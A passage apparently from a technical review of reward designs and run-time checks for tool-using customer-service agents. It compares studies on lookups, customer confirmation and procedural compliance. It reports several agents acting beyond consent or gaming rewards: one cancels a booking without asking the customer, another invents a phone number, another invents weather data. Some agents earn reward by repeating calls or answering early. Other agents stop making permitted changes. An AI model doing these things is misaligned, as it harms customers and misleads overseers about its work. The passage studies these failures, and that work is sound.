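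In one published example, a customer who keeps flattering the agent wants to cancel two reservations and change a third to a nonstop flight. The untrained model took 56 turns and got both expected calls wrong, while the trained one took 28 and got both right. Modecrua and colleagues list "eliminating redundant summarization and confirmation steps" among the improvements.

Some of those steps may well have been redundant. But in the abridged transcript, the trained agent opens the customer's profile at turn 5 and three reservations at turns 7, 9 and 11, then cancels one of them, M20IZO, at turn 13. Turn 12 must be the result of the last lookup, so the customer apparently had no turn to approve the details. On the natural reading of the airline policy, the agent assumed the customer's confirmation.

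Confirmation mattered here because the untrained model had guessed that M20IZO, a one-stop trip from New York to Orlando, was the booking the customer wanted to change. The trained agent cancelled it and then searched for direct flights on the same route. The benchmark counted both calls as correct, so the customer may have wanted this, but a short question would have confirmed it. The full transcripts are unpublished, and a single conversation can't show how often the trained agent skipped the question.

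### Credit for matching a reference solution

A developer can avoid paying for pointless lookups by rewarding only those that appear in a reference solution. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, tried this at IBM with 20 simulated services, including banking, travel booking and online shopping. A language model, the teacher, worked through about 11,000 conversations with these services, and its tool calls became the reference solutions. The reward for an attempt is a weighted sum:

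R = 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × coverage + 0.15 × efficiency + 0.2 × tool names + 0.1 × argument values

- Validity is the average quality of the agent's calls, with partial credit for a call that names a real tool but fails when it runs.
- Coverage is the share of reference steps that the agent made in the right order. A step earns nothing if the agent made it before another step on which it depends.
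- The tool-name bonus is the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference solution.
- Argument values score how many of the details in matched calls are right.
- Efficiency is zero or negative. It penalises calls beyond a budget of one and a half times the reference number, rounded up.

Whether this reward pays for a lookup that merely confirms what the customer said depends on the teacher. Take the Boston cancellation again, with valid calls and correct arguments throughout, and assume that a step earns no coverage if the agent skipped a step it depends on:

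| Reference solution | Agent cancels without a lookup | Agent looks up, then cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Lookup and cancellation, no dependency recorded | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Lookup and cancellation, dependency recorded | 0.80 | 1.30 |

If the teacher made the lookup, the agent loses 0.25 or 0.5 by skipping it. If the teacher skipped it, an agent that makes the lookup stays within the call budget but loses 0.1 from the tool-name bonus, because only half of its calls now use a tool from the reference solution.

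Abdelaziz and colleagues replay each reference conversation to check that the calls run without too many errors. This detects broken calls but would miss a teacher that cancelled a reservation without checking eligibility. They also use a language model to identify which tools depend on each other, based on whether one must run before the other or supplies an input the other needs. A cancellation tool needs only a reservation number, which the customer has already given, so the model could easily miss a dependency that exists only in the operator policy.

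The training raised all four models' average scores on τ²-bench by 3.5 to 6.8 points. The researchers then retrained Qwen3-4B, removing one part of the reward each time. In the table, BFCL refers to the multi-turn section of the BFCL function-calling benchmark.

| Reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench average |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 |
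| Without the call penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 |
| Without the tool-name bonus | 23.0 | 27.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 |
| Call budget with no slack | 22.4 | 25.5 |

Abdelaziz and colleagues emphasise the tool-name bonus and the slack in the budget, which mattered most across all their benchmarks combined. In service conversations, however, the tool-name bonus added only 0.8 points, and removing the credit for making the listed steps in order did no harm. Removing the slack lowered the score by 3.1 points, while removing the call penalty altogether lowered it by 0.1. A strict limit on tool calls was therefore worse than no limit, so developers who try to train "unnecessary" lookups out of an agent may make it perform worse. These appear to be single training runs, so differences of a point or less mean little, and the study doesn't measure how often the agents skipped a required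 step.

Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, deliberately reward a confirming lookup. They trained small models on simulated versions of Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. When a user asks for a new page under an existing one, the agent earns a small bonus, typically 0.05 to 0.20, for opening the existing page first. It gets the bonus only if it then makes a valid write call, so it can't earn the bonus by reading alone.

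The trained models scored 0.95 to 1.00 on four of the five types of task, but were tested only on the 6 to 12 prompts they had trained on, and there was no comparison without the bonus. The fifth type gave a flat 0.25 for every call, up to a maximum of 1. In one rollout, an untrained model made the same write call nine times and received the maximum score.

### Credit for changing the answer

*TACO* needs no list of approved calls. It scores tool use by whether the agent's answer improved, and its experiments involve questions about images, where the tool is code that crops or enlarges part of the picture. Just before the tool call, the training software makes the model commit to an answer. It does so again once the model has seen the result and thought about it. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and no answer 0. The value of the tool use is the difference:

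Δ = score after − score before

A lookup that corrects a wrong answer is worth +2, one that spoils a right answer −2, and one that changes nothing 0. A second rule then decides which parts of the rollout share in the credit or blame for the final answer:

| Before the call | After the call | What the final answer's score affects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The whole rollout gets credit |
| Right | Right | Only the reasoning before the call gets credit |
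| Right | Wrong | Only the call and later reasoning get blame |
| Wrong | Wrong | Only the reasoning before the call gets blame |

On image questions, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best comparable tool-using model, and answered faster because it made fewer calls. On a subset of five benchmarks, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 67.5% when the reward added the two scores instead of subtracting them, because the model could then get a higher reward by writing its answer early. Subtracting the scores removes that incentive, but it may still reward a model for deliberately giving a wrong answer before the call and correcting it afterward.

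The second row of the table is the problem for a service agent. Suppose the Boston customer really did book this morning. The agent would already have decided to cancel before the lookup, and the record wouldn't change that decision, so the lookup would score 0. The credit for the correct decision would go to the earlier reasoning, which here amounts to believing the customer. If the booking were actually 13 days old, the same lookup would earn +2.

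Averaged over many customers, half of Δ is the share of decisions that lookups correct minus the share they make wrong, which is the gain from the earlier theory. The method is therefore useful for finding out which checks change decisions, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a check that usually doesn't change them. It also gives several calls a single combined score, so it couldn't distinguish the required lookup from three unnecessary ones scored with it.

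### Penalties for acting too soon

A developer can withhold the reward from an agent that acts before checking, instead of rewarding the check itself. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) edited existing tool-use conversations to create five situations. Depending on the situation, the agent should act because it has everything it needs, first ask the user for a missing value, first fetch the value with a tool, decline because no suitable tool exists, or stop because the task is done. If a value is missing and the agent acts anyway, the rollout ends with a reward of zero.

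Their study shows that a model can notice a missing value and still fail to ask for it. Before training, Qwen3-8B mentioned the missing value in its reasoning 95% of the time but asked the user for it in only 65% of cases. In one response, the model ended its reasoning by deciding to ask for the user's phone number, but then called the tool with +1234567890. Among responses that mentioned the missing value, training raised the share that correctly asked for it from 68.8% to 83.2%. When nothing was missing, the model still chose the right tool 97% of the time.

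Much of the improvement came from the edited conversations. With an ordinary reward for each step, using them instead of the original data raised the BFCL multi-turn score from 47.2% to 51.9%. The complete method reached 55.2%. It adds a signal that compares how well each word the model wrote fits the actual situation with how well it fits a contrasting one, so the model can learn even when every attempt in a group gets the same reward.

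This method would penalize a lookup that only confirms what the customer has said. If the customer has supplied the reservation number, the cancellation tool has all the arguments it needs, so the situation counts as ready for action and any extra call halves the reward. To use the method for eligibility checks, a developer would have to treat the booking date as missing until the agent has read it in the record, even if the customer has already stated it. A developer could handle consent the same way, with the customer's agreement to the details as the missing item, but Lu and colleagues tested only missing information.

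*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the delivery company Meituan, uses a language model as the judge. The agent handles complaints about food deliveries and can offer a voucher. After each turn, the judge scores the agent on four principles, one of which gives zero if the agent offers a voucher before it has enough information, such as a description or a photo. This rewards the agent for finding out what happened even when the customer's complaint turns out to be true. The order details are already in the agent's prompt, so the principle mostly concerns its questions to the customer.

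Removing the judge from the training of the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the model's score for logic and procedure from 10.07 to 9.56 out of 12. Training on the judge alone, with no reward for customer satisfaction and no penalty for vouchers, raised the score slightly to 10.21, but satisfaction fell from 2.74 to 2.42 out of 5, and the agent gave vouchers in 41.2% of conversations instead of 30.8%. Better procedure by the judge's standards did not by itself lead to better decisions. The judge also made mistakes. In a published example, it gave full marks for factual quality to an agent that told a customer their food was on its way out without having checked. None of the four principles requires the agent to get a "yes" from the customer.

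### Paying for the question itself

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues at Ant Group, 2025) describes what appears to be the only experiment of this kind that directly rewards an agent for asking permission. The study focused on security and sorted requests into harmless, malicious and sensitive. A sensitive request is legitimate but risky, such as deleting a folder. The agent must respond with a check tag that asks the user to approve the action, and the training software answers "yes" or "no" at random.

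Provided that the output is well formed, the reward for a sensitive request is 1 if

- the agent asked, and
- it then acted after a "yes" or held back after a "no".

For a consequential tool call, the reward is 0 unless the agent asks the user for confirmation and obeys the answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, an agent that never asks earns 0, one that asks and then acts regardless earns 0.5 on average, and one that asks and obeys earns 1. Without the random "no", the agent could earn the full reward by asking and ignoring the answer. To stop the agent from asking about everything, the reward for a harmless request is 0 if the check tag appears.

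| Model | Sensitive requests, score | BFCL-Live, score |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0 | 75.2 |
| 7B, with a prompt guard | 25.4 | 58.9 |
| 7B, trained on user requests | 98.9 | 54.7 |
| 7B, trained on user requests and tool threats | 97.3 | 54.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 0 | 74.8 |
| 14B, with a prompt guard | 40.6 | 32.9 |
| 14B, trained on user requests | 99.7 | 32.2 |
| 14B, trained on user requests and tool threats | 86.2 | 42.2 |

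So a model can learn to ask quite reliably. The untrained models' scores of zero probably exaggerate the change, because a model that had never learned the check tag might ask in ordinary words and get no credit. The test requests also came from the same kind of synthetic data as the training requests.

As the last column shows, the trained models lost between 20 and 43 points on BFCL-Live, a public function-calling test. Sha and colleagues nevertheless conclude that general performance doesn't fall significantly, and on their own test of harmless requests, the 7B model trained on user requests did improve, from 56.0 to 97.0. Some of the BFCL-Live loss may come from asking or refusing where the benchmark expects an immediate call, and some may come from worse tool use. The published scores don't separate the two.

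For customer service, the main gap is that the simulated user answers by coin toss without reading the question. A "no" is equally likely whether the agent names the right booking or refund or the wrong one. In the published example, the tag contains only the name of the deletion tool, not the folder to be deleted. An agent could therefore earn the full reward while giving the customer nothing to check, and the experiment can't show whether asking leads to more correct decisions. Replacing the coin toss with a simulator that objects to wrong details would test this with the same reward formula, but no one seems to have published such an experiment.

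## Training experiments that score the whole procedure

Rewarding calls one at a time makes it hard to reward their order or notice a missing step. A developer can instead compare the whole finished run with the written procedure and give it a single score. Three studies have trained models in roughly this way, on arithmetic, genetics and web search rather than customer service. All three report that the models followed procedure better. It is less clear whether this led to better answers, and only the genetics study changed the reward while keeping everything else the same.

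### From rules to a compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez write a procedure as a list of rules in AgentLTL, a language based on temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "after every search, the agent must eventually cite something". A program checks the finished run against the rules without a language-model judge. (The same rules can also block calls while the agent works.) Each rule has a weight, and the score is

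compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules).

| Kind of rule | What the program checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent used the tool for the correct branch and not the one for the other branch | 2 |
| Arguments from the prompt | Calls contain the values given in the task | 1.5 |
| Overall order | The required calls occur in sequence | 4 |
| Pairwise order | One particular call came before another | 3 |
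| Counts | The agent made the right number of calls | 3 |
| Exact arguments | Every argument is right, including values computed along the way | 1 |

Exact arguments have a low weight because one early arithmetic error changes every later value, and the agent would otherwise lose most of its score for it.

In one task, the first tool returns the numbers 8, 2 and 46. The agent must pass each to a second tool and then add the results with a third. The second tool returns 11 every time, so the answer is 33. Six rules apply, with a total weight of 17. If the agent calls the adding tool before it has processed the numbers, it breaks only the main order rule and scores 1 − 4/17 = 0.76. If it leaves out one of the three calls to the second tool, it breaks two count rules and scores 1 − 6/17 = 0.65.

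The training reward combines this score with two others:

R = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × closeness

The answer term is 1 for the right number, 0.1 for a wrong number in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Closeness is e^(−d), where d counts the edits that would turn the agent's calls into a reference run. A missing, extra or different call counts as 1, and the right tool with the wrong arguments counts as 0.5. For the same task, this gives the following rewards:

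| Run | Compliance | Edits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five calls, right answer | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All five calls, wrong number reported at the end | 1.00 | 0 | 0.78 |
| One middle call skipped and its result guessed, right answer | 0.65 | 1 | 0.67 |
| No calls, right answer guessed | 0.00 | 5 | 0.25 |

This is a bonus and not a condition for earning the rest of the reward, so a run that skips a step still earns most of it. The scoring also ranks a run that follows every step but fails above one that skips a step and happens to succeed. With similar weights in customer service, an agent could earn more by completing every check and refunding the wrong amount than by skipping one check and refunding the right amount.

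### What the trained model learned

Elkoussy and Perez used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 300 examples, with 16 attempts at each. The examples came from 15 procedural patterns, most of which needed three to seven calls. The tools had uninformative names such as "tool_a", and each did fixed integer arithmetic, so an agent that followed the instructions could always get the right answer.

| Test | Tasks | Accuracy before, after | Compliance before, after |
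|---|---|---|---|
| Training patterns, new numbers | 83 | 4.8%, 67.5% | 0.564, 0.850 |
| The same with extra calls added | 100 | 12.0%, 46.0% | 0.619, 0.769 |
| Unseen patterns | 39 | 7.7%, 46.2% | 0.628, 0.803 |
| Unseen tool names | 39 | 23.1%, 61.5% | 0.647, 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4%, 57.2% | 0.562, 0.775 |

The model went from 3 correct tasks to 18 on two patterns it had not trained on. One is a loop that continues until a running total reaches a target, and the other is a repeated choice between two tools. The model therefore seems to have learned something about following instructions in sequence, beyond the 15 patterns it trained on.

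Part of the gain on the full benchmark probably came from the model learning when to stop. The untrained model averaged 50.5 calls per task, often cycling through the tools without making progress, while the trained model averaged 9.1. The number of calls hardly changed on the smaller tests, so stopping earlier can't explain the gains there.

On one pattern, a small nested loop, accuracy fell after training from six tasks out of seven to one, and compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model had passed with very short runs that never carried out the loop, while the trained model attempted the loop and failed. If so, runs that skipped most of the procedure had scored 0.956 under the rules, which is worrying in a reward.

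### Why the gains can't be credited to the procedure

Elkoussy and Perez compare the trained model with the untrained one, but they do not train a control model on the answer alone or vary the weights in the reward. A quarter of the reward was for the right answer, so a model trained only on answers might have improved less, equally, or more.

They argue that the joint rise in compliance, correctness and closeness during training rules out gaming, since a model that maximised compliance alone could produce nearly empty runs. (An empty run would score zero in the example above, but the nested loop suggests that the worry is justified for some patterns.) The joint rise is decent evidence that the model didn't sacrifice correct answers for compliance, but it can't show which part of the reward caused the improvement.

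Rewarding procedure would also look good on these tasks because an agent that skips a middle call lacks a number it needs for the sum, so teaching it to make the call teaches it to get the answer. A service agent, by contrast, can cancel an eligible booking without asking the customer first. The tasks also have no customer who could misstate a fact, object or withdraw.

Even on this benchmark, higher compliance with the procedure doesn't always mean more correct answers. Without training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the benchmark correctly, but its compliance score was 0.735 and it satisfied the overall order rules in only 15% of checks. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.874, but answered only 43.3% correctly. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the order violations to models making several calls at once when the procedure requires them one after another. With deterministic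 tools, making the calls at once often doesn't change the calculated result.

### A clinical procedure with an outcome-only control

Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, ran the missing comparison. The task is to judge how strongly published experiments support the claim that a gene causes a disease. Experts at the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen) do this under a standard operating procedure. They sort the evidence into categories, such as animal models or experiments in which restoring the gene reverses the disease, then choose one of five grades, from "Definitive" down to "No Known Disease Relationship".

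The researchers tried two arrangements. In one, a single model reads the articles, lists the evidence and gives the grade. In the other, only a supervisor model is trained. It decides which of six specialised helper models should examine which article, then grades the case from their reports.

The outcome reward depends on how many grades the model is off:

outcome = 4 × (1 − 0.5 × grades off)

The process reward compares the supervisor's calls, or the single model's evidence list, with what the experts recorded. It uses F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

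process = 8 × F1³ − 4

The supervisor also loses 0.5 for each malformed call. Both rewards run from −4 to 4, and the combined reward gives them equal weight.

One published case shows the effect of the process reward. An article on the gene OCRL describes zebrafish that develop signs of Lowe syndrome when researchers suppress the gene and recover when they restore it. The experts recorded two kinds of evidence, the animal model and the rescue. The single model listed only the animal model but still gave the correct grade, "Definitive". Its evidence list has an F1 of 0.67, so its process reward is about −1.6 and its combined reward is about 1.2 instead of 4. A complete evidence list with a grade one step too low would have earned 3, so, as with AgentLTL, a complete procedure with a slightly wrong answer scores higher than an incomplete procedure with the right answer.

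The test covered 220 gene–disease pairs from expert panels whose cases the models hadn't trained on. In the table, "procedure exactly right" means that the single model listed exactly the experts' evidence or the supervisor made exactly the right calls.

| Model | Correct grades: outcome only | Correct grades: combined | Difference in cases | Procedure exactly right: outcome only | Procedure exactly right: combined |
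|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 1.7B | 77.7% | 78.2% | +1 | 8.2% | 33.2% |
| Single, 4B | 78.2% | 78.6% | +1 | 9.5% | 38.2% |
| Single, 8B | 76.4% | 79.5% | +7 | 11.8% | 32.3% |
| Supervisor, 1.7B | 78.6% | 75.0% | −8 | 11.4% | 39.5% |
| Supervisor, 4B | 73.2% | 73.2% | 0 | 8.2% | 45.5% |
| Supervisor, 8B | 70.5% | 71.8% | +3 | 12.7% | 45.9% |

With the process reward added, models got the procedure exactly right about three to five times as often. Their final grades barely improved, from 1,000 correct out of 1,320 across all six settings with the outcome reward alone to 1,004 with both rewards. The combined reward did better in four of the six settings, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, but two of those wins are by a single case and the one loss is the largest difference in the table. Their abstract gives 75.0% against 73.2% for the 4B supervisor, but the higher figure comes from a version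 in which they had also fine-tuned the helpers. The two rewards tie when the helpers are the same.

Outcome-only training lowered the F1 for evidence below the untrained model's in all six settings, although the share of exactly correct evidence lists rose slightly in four of them. The single 4B model's share of correct grades rose from 4.5% to 78.2%, but its evidence list was exactly correct in under a tenth of cases. It is probably relying on other clues, such as which grades are common.

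The experiment with the supervisor may understate how much good calls help. To save computing time, Lee and colleagues didn't run the helpers during training and supplied the experts' findings instead. In the test, the helpers were ordinary untrained models, so calling the right one didn't guarantee a correct report. This difference can't explain the single model's results, because that model had no helpers.

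So a process reward can greatly improve how well a model follows a procedure without making its decisions noticeably better or worse. This may still be useful for ClinGen, since clinicians need to see the evidence behind a grade and update it when new studies appear.

### Judging whether the agent looked up enough

Both of these process rewards need a reference, such as a correct run or an expert's record. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) covers search agents at Tencent, where most user questions have no answer key. Li, Hu and Wang split the agent into a planner, which makes the tool calls, and a summariser, which writes the answer from what the planner found. They trained only the planner.

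A judge model takes the question and the planner's tool calls and outputs 1 if the planner gathered everything it needed or 0 if it left something out. The reward is the average of several such scores, minus penalties for repeated and failed calls, and does not depend on the quality of the final answer. Badly formatted runs get −1.

In one example, the agent had to find the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. It searched for Beijing's weather, made up a typical range for Shanghai and subtracted. A judge of the answer accepted the result, but the completeness judge flagged that the agent had never searched for Shanghai's weather. Similarly, the agent in rollout B of the Boston example accepts the booking time without checking it.

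To compare the two kinds of reward, the researchers had people label 925 runs as correct or incorrect. The completeness judgement agreed with the human label 74.6% of the time, and the answer judgement did 65.3% of the time. Asking a model whether the agent looked up enough therefore appears to be a better guide to correctness than asking it whether the answer is correct.

The published F1 scores make this less impressive. Assuming that they treat correct runs as the positive class, as is usual, the approximate counts follow from the arithmetic:

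| What the judge assessed | Correct runs accepted | Incorrect runs rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 513 | 91 | 65.3% |
| Completeness of the tool calls | 648 | 42 | 74.6% |

At least 648 of the 925 runs were therefore correct, so a judge that accepted every run would have agreed with people at least 70% of the time. The completeness judge did better overall because it rejected fewer good runs, but it caught fewer than half as many bad ones. That may be acceptable for a search agent, but a company that wants to detect skipped checks would mainly care about catching the bad runs.

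The planner nevertheless gave better final results. The researchers tested it on 855 Chinese factual questions, scoring responses against an answer key. They had first trained each model to imitate a stronger one, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

| Training | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agent, imitation only | 37.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole agent, then answer reward | 40.0% | 45.2% |
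| Planner alone, imitation only | 39.4% | 44.4% |
| Planner alone, then completeness reward | 45.6% | 51.6% |

The 8B planner finished 6.4 percentage points ahead, but 3 of those points came from training the planner separately, before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then added 7.2 points with the completeness reward and 3.8 with the answer reward. This 3.4-point difference is still a real advantage, but the answer reward was a weak baseline because it relied on a model's judgment rather than a comparison with an answer key. The training algorithm also mattered. With GRPO, the 8B planner reached 47.4%.

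Li and colleagues had also removed every question that either of two large models could answer without tools. The remaining questions nearly always require searching, which makes them a favourable test for a reward that encourages it.

### Steps that produce the answer and steps that authorise the action

These results fit together better if we distinguish two jobs a step can do. A step produces the answer if the agent needs its result to get the outcome right, as with the search for Shanghai's weather or a number that goes into a sum. A step authorises an action if the agent isn't allowed to act without it, even though skipping it wouldn't change the outcome. When a customer is entitled to cancel and certain to agree, the lookup and the customer's "yes" only authorise the cancellation.

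Rewarding the steps that produce an answer often improves accuracy. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 33.1% before training, 53.8% after training on the final answer, 63.7% after training on the steps alone, and 57.4% after training on an equal mixture of the two. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that rewarding the steps also beat an outcome-only reward for agents that analyse data, with 78.7% and 64.8% accuracy on two benchmarks.

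*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether whole solutions were right, then tested whether they could find the first wrong step. The training helped less with agent runs than with mathematics. The paper's explanation is that checking a mathematical answer usually means checking each line, while an agent often fails because of an action it never took. A missing confirmation is this kind of failure, so there is no faulty line to find.

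A step can be hard to reward even when it produces the answer. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), simulated users leave out details that the agent needs. A bonus for asking about those details gave a different signal from the ordinary task reward in only 6.6% of groups in one setting and 1.9% in another. In the first setting, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the opening message. Timing mattered more than willingness to ask: asking whenever something was missing recovered 12% of what the agent would have gained from the full reply, while a single question at the right point recovered 41%.

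For steps that only authorise an action, the best evidence comes from Li and Shi, who chose rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds. Agents in small simulated administration and customer-service tasks had to verify a precondition before acting, read a record before changing it, and not repeat a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every run. Adding a penalty for each violation brought violations close to zero. Success stayed high but did not increase, as one would expect with rules that don't affect it.

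Besides the penalty, the full method gave credit for each completed required step, started from a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, and phased out the extra rewards once the agent complied. Without the credit and the examples, training didn't reliably produce agents that were both compliant and successful. With only the penalty and no outcome reward, the agents learned to do nothing, so success fell to zero in every training run.

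Yu found much the same pattern on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted hostile instructions. The first two trained versions of Qwen3-8B learned to imitate selected runs of their own. The other two did the same, then learned to prefer successful, compliant runs to a particular kind of bad run.

| Training | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Imitating successful runs | 30.8% | 35.4% |
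| Imitating successful runs that broke no rule | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Also preferring them to failed runs that broke no rule | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Also preferring them to runs that broke a rule | 10.3% | 39.9% |

Filtering out successes that broke the rules changed little, since most successes already followed them. Showing the model its own violations as bad examples cut violations by about two-thirds, and the share of completed tasks stayed at around 40% on average. But success rates on some types of task changed a lot. In one training run, success on travel tasks that need a write call fell from 64.3% to zero, while on office tasks it rose from 12.9% to 23.7%.

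In customer service, a lookup produces the answer when a customer is wrong about their booking, but only authorises the action when they are right. If 5% of customers are wrong, even a perfect reward for lookups can correct at most 11 cases in a test of 220. The two rewards in the clinical study differed by up to 8 cases in either direction, so an average over all customers could easily hide the effect. A developer who wants to see it should report accuracy for mistaken customers separately.

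## Run-time experiments: requiring the steps without training

Training changes many of a model's habits at once, so when a trained agent makes better decisions, it's hard to tell how much the required steps contributed. Several teams have instead left the model unchanged and put software between it and the database. The software checks each proposed tool call and holds back any write call made before the required steps are done. Running the same model on the same tasks with and without this software gives a more direct estimate of how many wrong decisions the steps prevent. If forcing an agent to follow a procedure doesn't improve its decisions, rewarding the procedure probably won't either.

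### Checking the record before a write

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tried this on τ²-bench's airline tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. In 78% of the unaided agent's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool returned an error, because the airline tools accept changes that the policy forbids.

One experiment added four read-only checks. Each is a short program that compares a proposed write call with the current records or with what the agent has read, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the agent can try something else. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain (30.8% to 43.1%). Of the 31 extra successes in the first experiment, 25 came from tasks where a check had blocked at least one call.

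To find out which checks were effective, the researchers audited the final four and a fifth that they later dropped. They compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and also removed the checks one at a time.

| Check | Calls blocked | Absent from the reference solution | Present in it | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 |
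| Agent has read the record it is changing | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage change follows the allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 |
| Basic-economy rule (left out of the final four) | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| Number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with nearly all of the 12-point gain. It never blocked a correct call, and it was the only check whose removal lowered success. But success fell by just 2 points, which is weak evidence that the check produced most of the gain. The software stops at the first check that rejects a call, so overlapping checks may have hidden some of the cancellation check's effect.

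Airline task 48, where the customer misstates when they booked, is more convincing. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while no setup without the checks did so more than once in 16.

The second row tests a required lookup, and its result doesn't support rewarding lookups. Removing the requirement to read the record raised success by 3 points, although a difference that small could be noise. The cancellation check works differently, because the program itself reads the booking and applies the eligibility rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence for checking eligibility in code than for requiring a weak model to open a record it may then misread.

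The same row gives some indication of how often an uninformed write is also wrong, which near-miss audits can't measure. Of the 90 calls that the agent made without reading the record, 70 (78%) were absent from the reference solution. The other 20, which the audit counts as false alarms, are near-misses that the software blocked before they happened. The 78% rate is probably too high for uninformed writes in general, because an agent can repeat a blocked call several times and may skip lookups more often on tasks it is failing anyway.

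GPT-5.2 gained a similar amount, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the experiment was not repeated, and the confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already reject many ineligible changes, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with a similar set of checks. Much of that drop came from a bug that blocked corrected calls.

*Think Before You Act* also found that code checks accounted for most of the improvement on airline tasks. In a single run of the 50 tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50% unaided, 68% with code checks alone and 72% when a judge model also answered questions about the conversation. The code reads only results the agent has already fetched, so it depends on the agent making the lookup first.

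Blocking can also stop an agent from making changes it should make. Kang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the airline tasks with ToolGuard, the code guards that the IBM team reused for its near-miss audit. With the guards, success rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks that should end in a refusal, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks that call for a permitted change. Overall success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. In a more extreme case, Yu's training produced an agent that broke no rules because it had stopped making changes.

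### Requiring the customer's "yes"

The best evidence on confirmation comes from Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*. They first examined which deviations from a reference solution are associated with failure. For each run, they counted how far the numbers of write calls and lookups each differed from the reference, then fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the two counts. The table gives the factor by which each additional deviation multiplies the odds of success.

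| Agent | Write calls, retail | Write calls, airline | Lookups, retail | Lookups, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Suppose GPT-5 has a 75% chance of success on an airline task, which is odds of 3 to 1. One write call too many or too few cuts the odds to 0.39 to 1, or a 28% chance. One lookup too many or too few leaves the chance at about 74%. Across the three models, a deviation in write calls lowers the odds by 55–92% in retail and 87–96% in the airline domain. (The paper's abstract gives the two upper figures the wrong way round.)

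Part of this result follows from the scoring, since an extra or missing write usually changes the final database and a lookup never does. The regression also counts calls regardless of what they were for, so an agent that opens the wrong booking instead of the right one shows no deviation. The result supports putting safeguards at write calls but provides little evidence about whether agents can safely skip lookups.

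The safeguard in SABER interrupts every write call. A second model briefly describes the call, its conditions and its effects in plain language and asks the customer to confirm. The agent then goes ahead or revises its plan. Separately, the second model can insert a reminder of the relevant rules before a write. The researchers tested the two parts on corrected versions of the τ-bench tasks, with Qwen3-Thinking as the agent.

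| Domain | Neither | Reminder only | Confirmation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Retail | 66.9% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.7% |

Forced confirmation raised success by 10.7 points in the airline domain and 13.6 in retail. The operator policy already included an instruction to ask, so the comparison is between an agent instructed to confirm and one forced to. If asking were the only difference, the gain would roughly measure how many more decisions are corrected by a "yes or no" from the customer, which is the quantity s in the earlier theory.

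That probably isn't the full explanation, because a reminder that never reached the customer worked just as well. Some of the benefit of confirmation may come from making the agent think again before it acts. The second model also wrote the summaries, and the choice of model mattered. With Qwen3-Thinking in both roles, the full system gained about 10 points on the corrected airline tasks, compared with nearly 20 when an instruction-tuned Qwen model did the checking. In their tests of the separate parts, Cuadron and colleagues also used a third measure, which summarises old parts of the conversation. The retail baseline in those tests is identical to that of the plain agent in their main results, so the "confirmation only" column may include the effect of those summaries.

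The full system helped other models less. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 went from 78.9% to 82.0% in the airline domain and from 81.4% to 83.0% in retail. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 8.2 points in the airline domain and lost 1.3 in retail.

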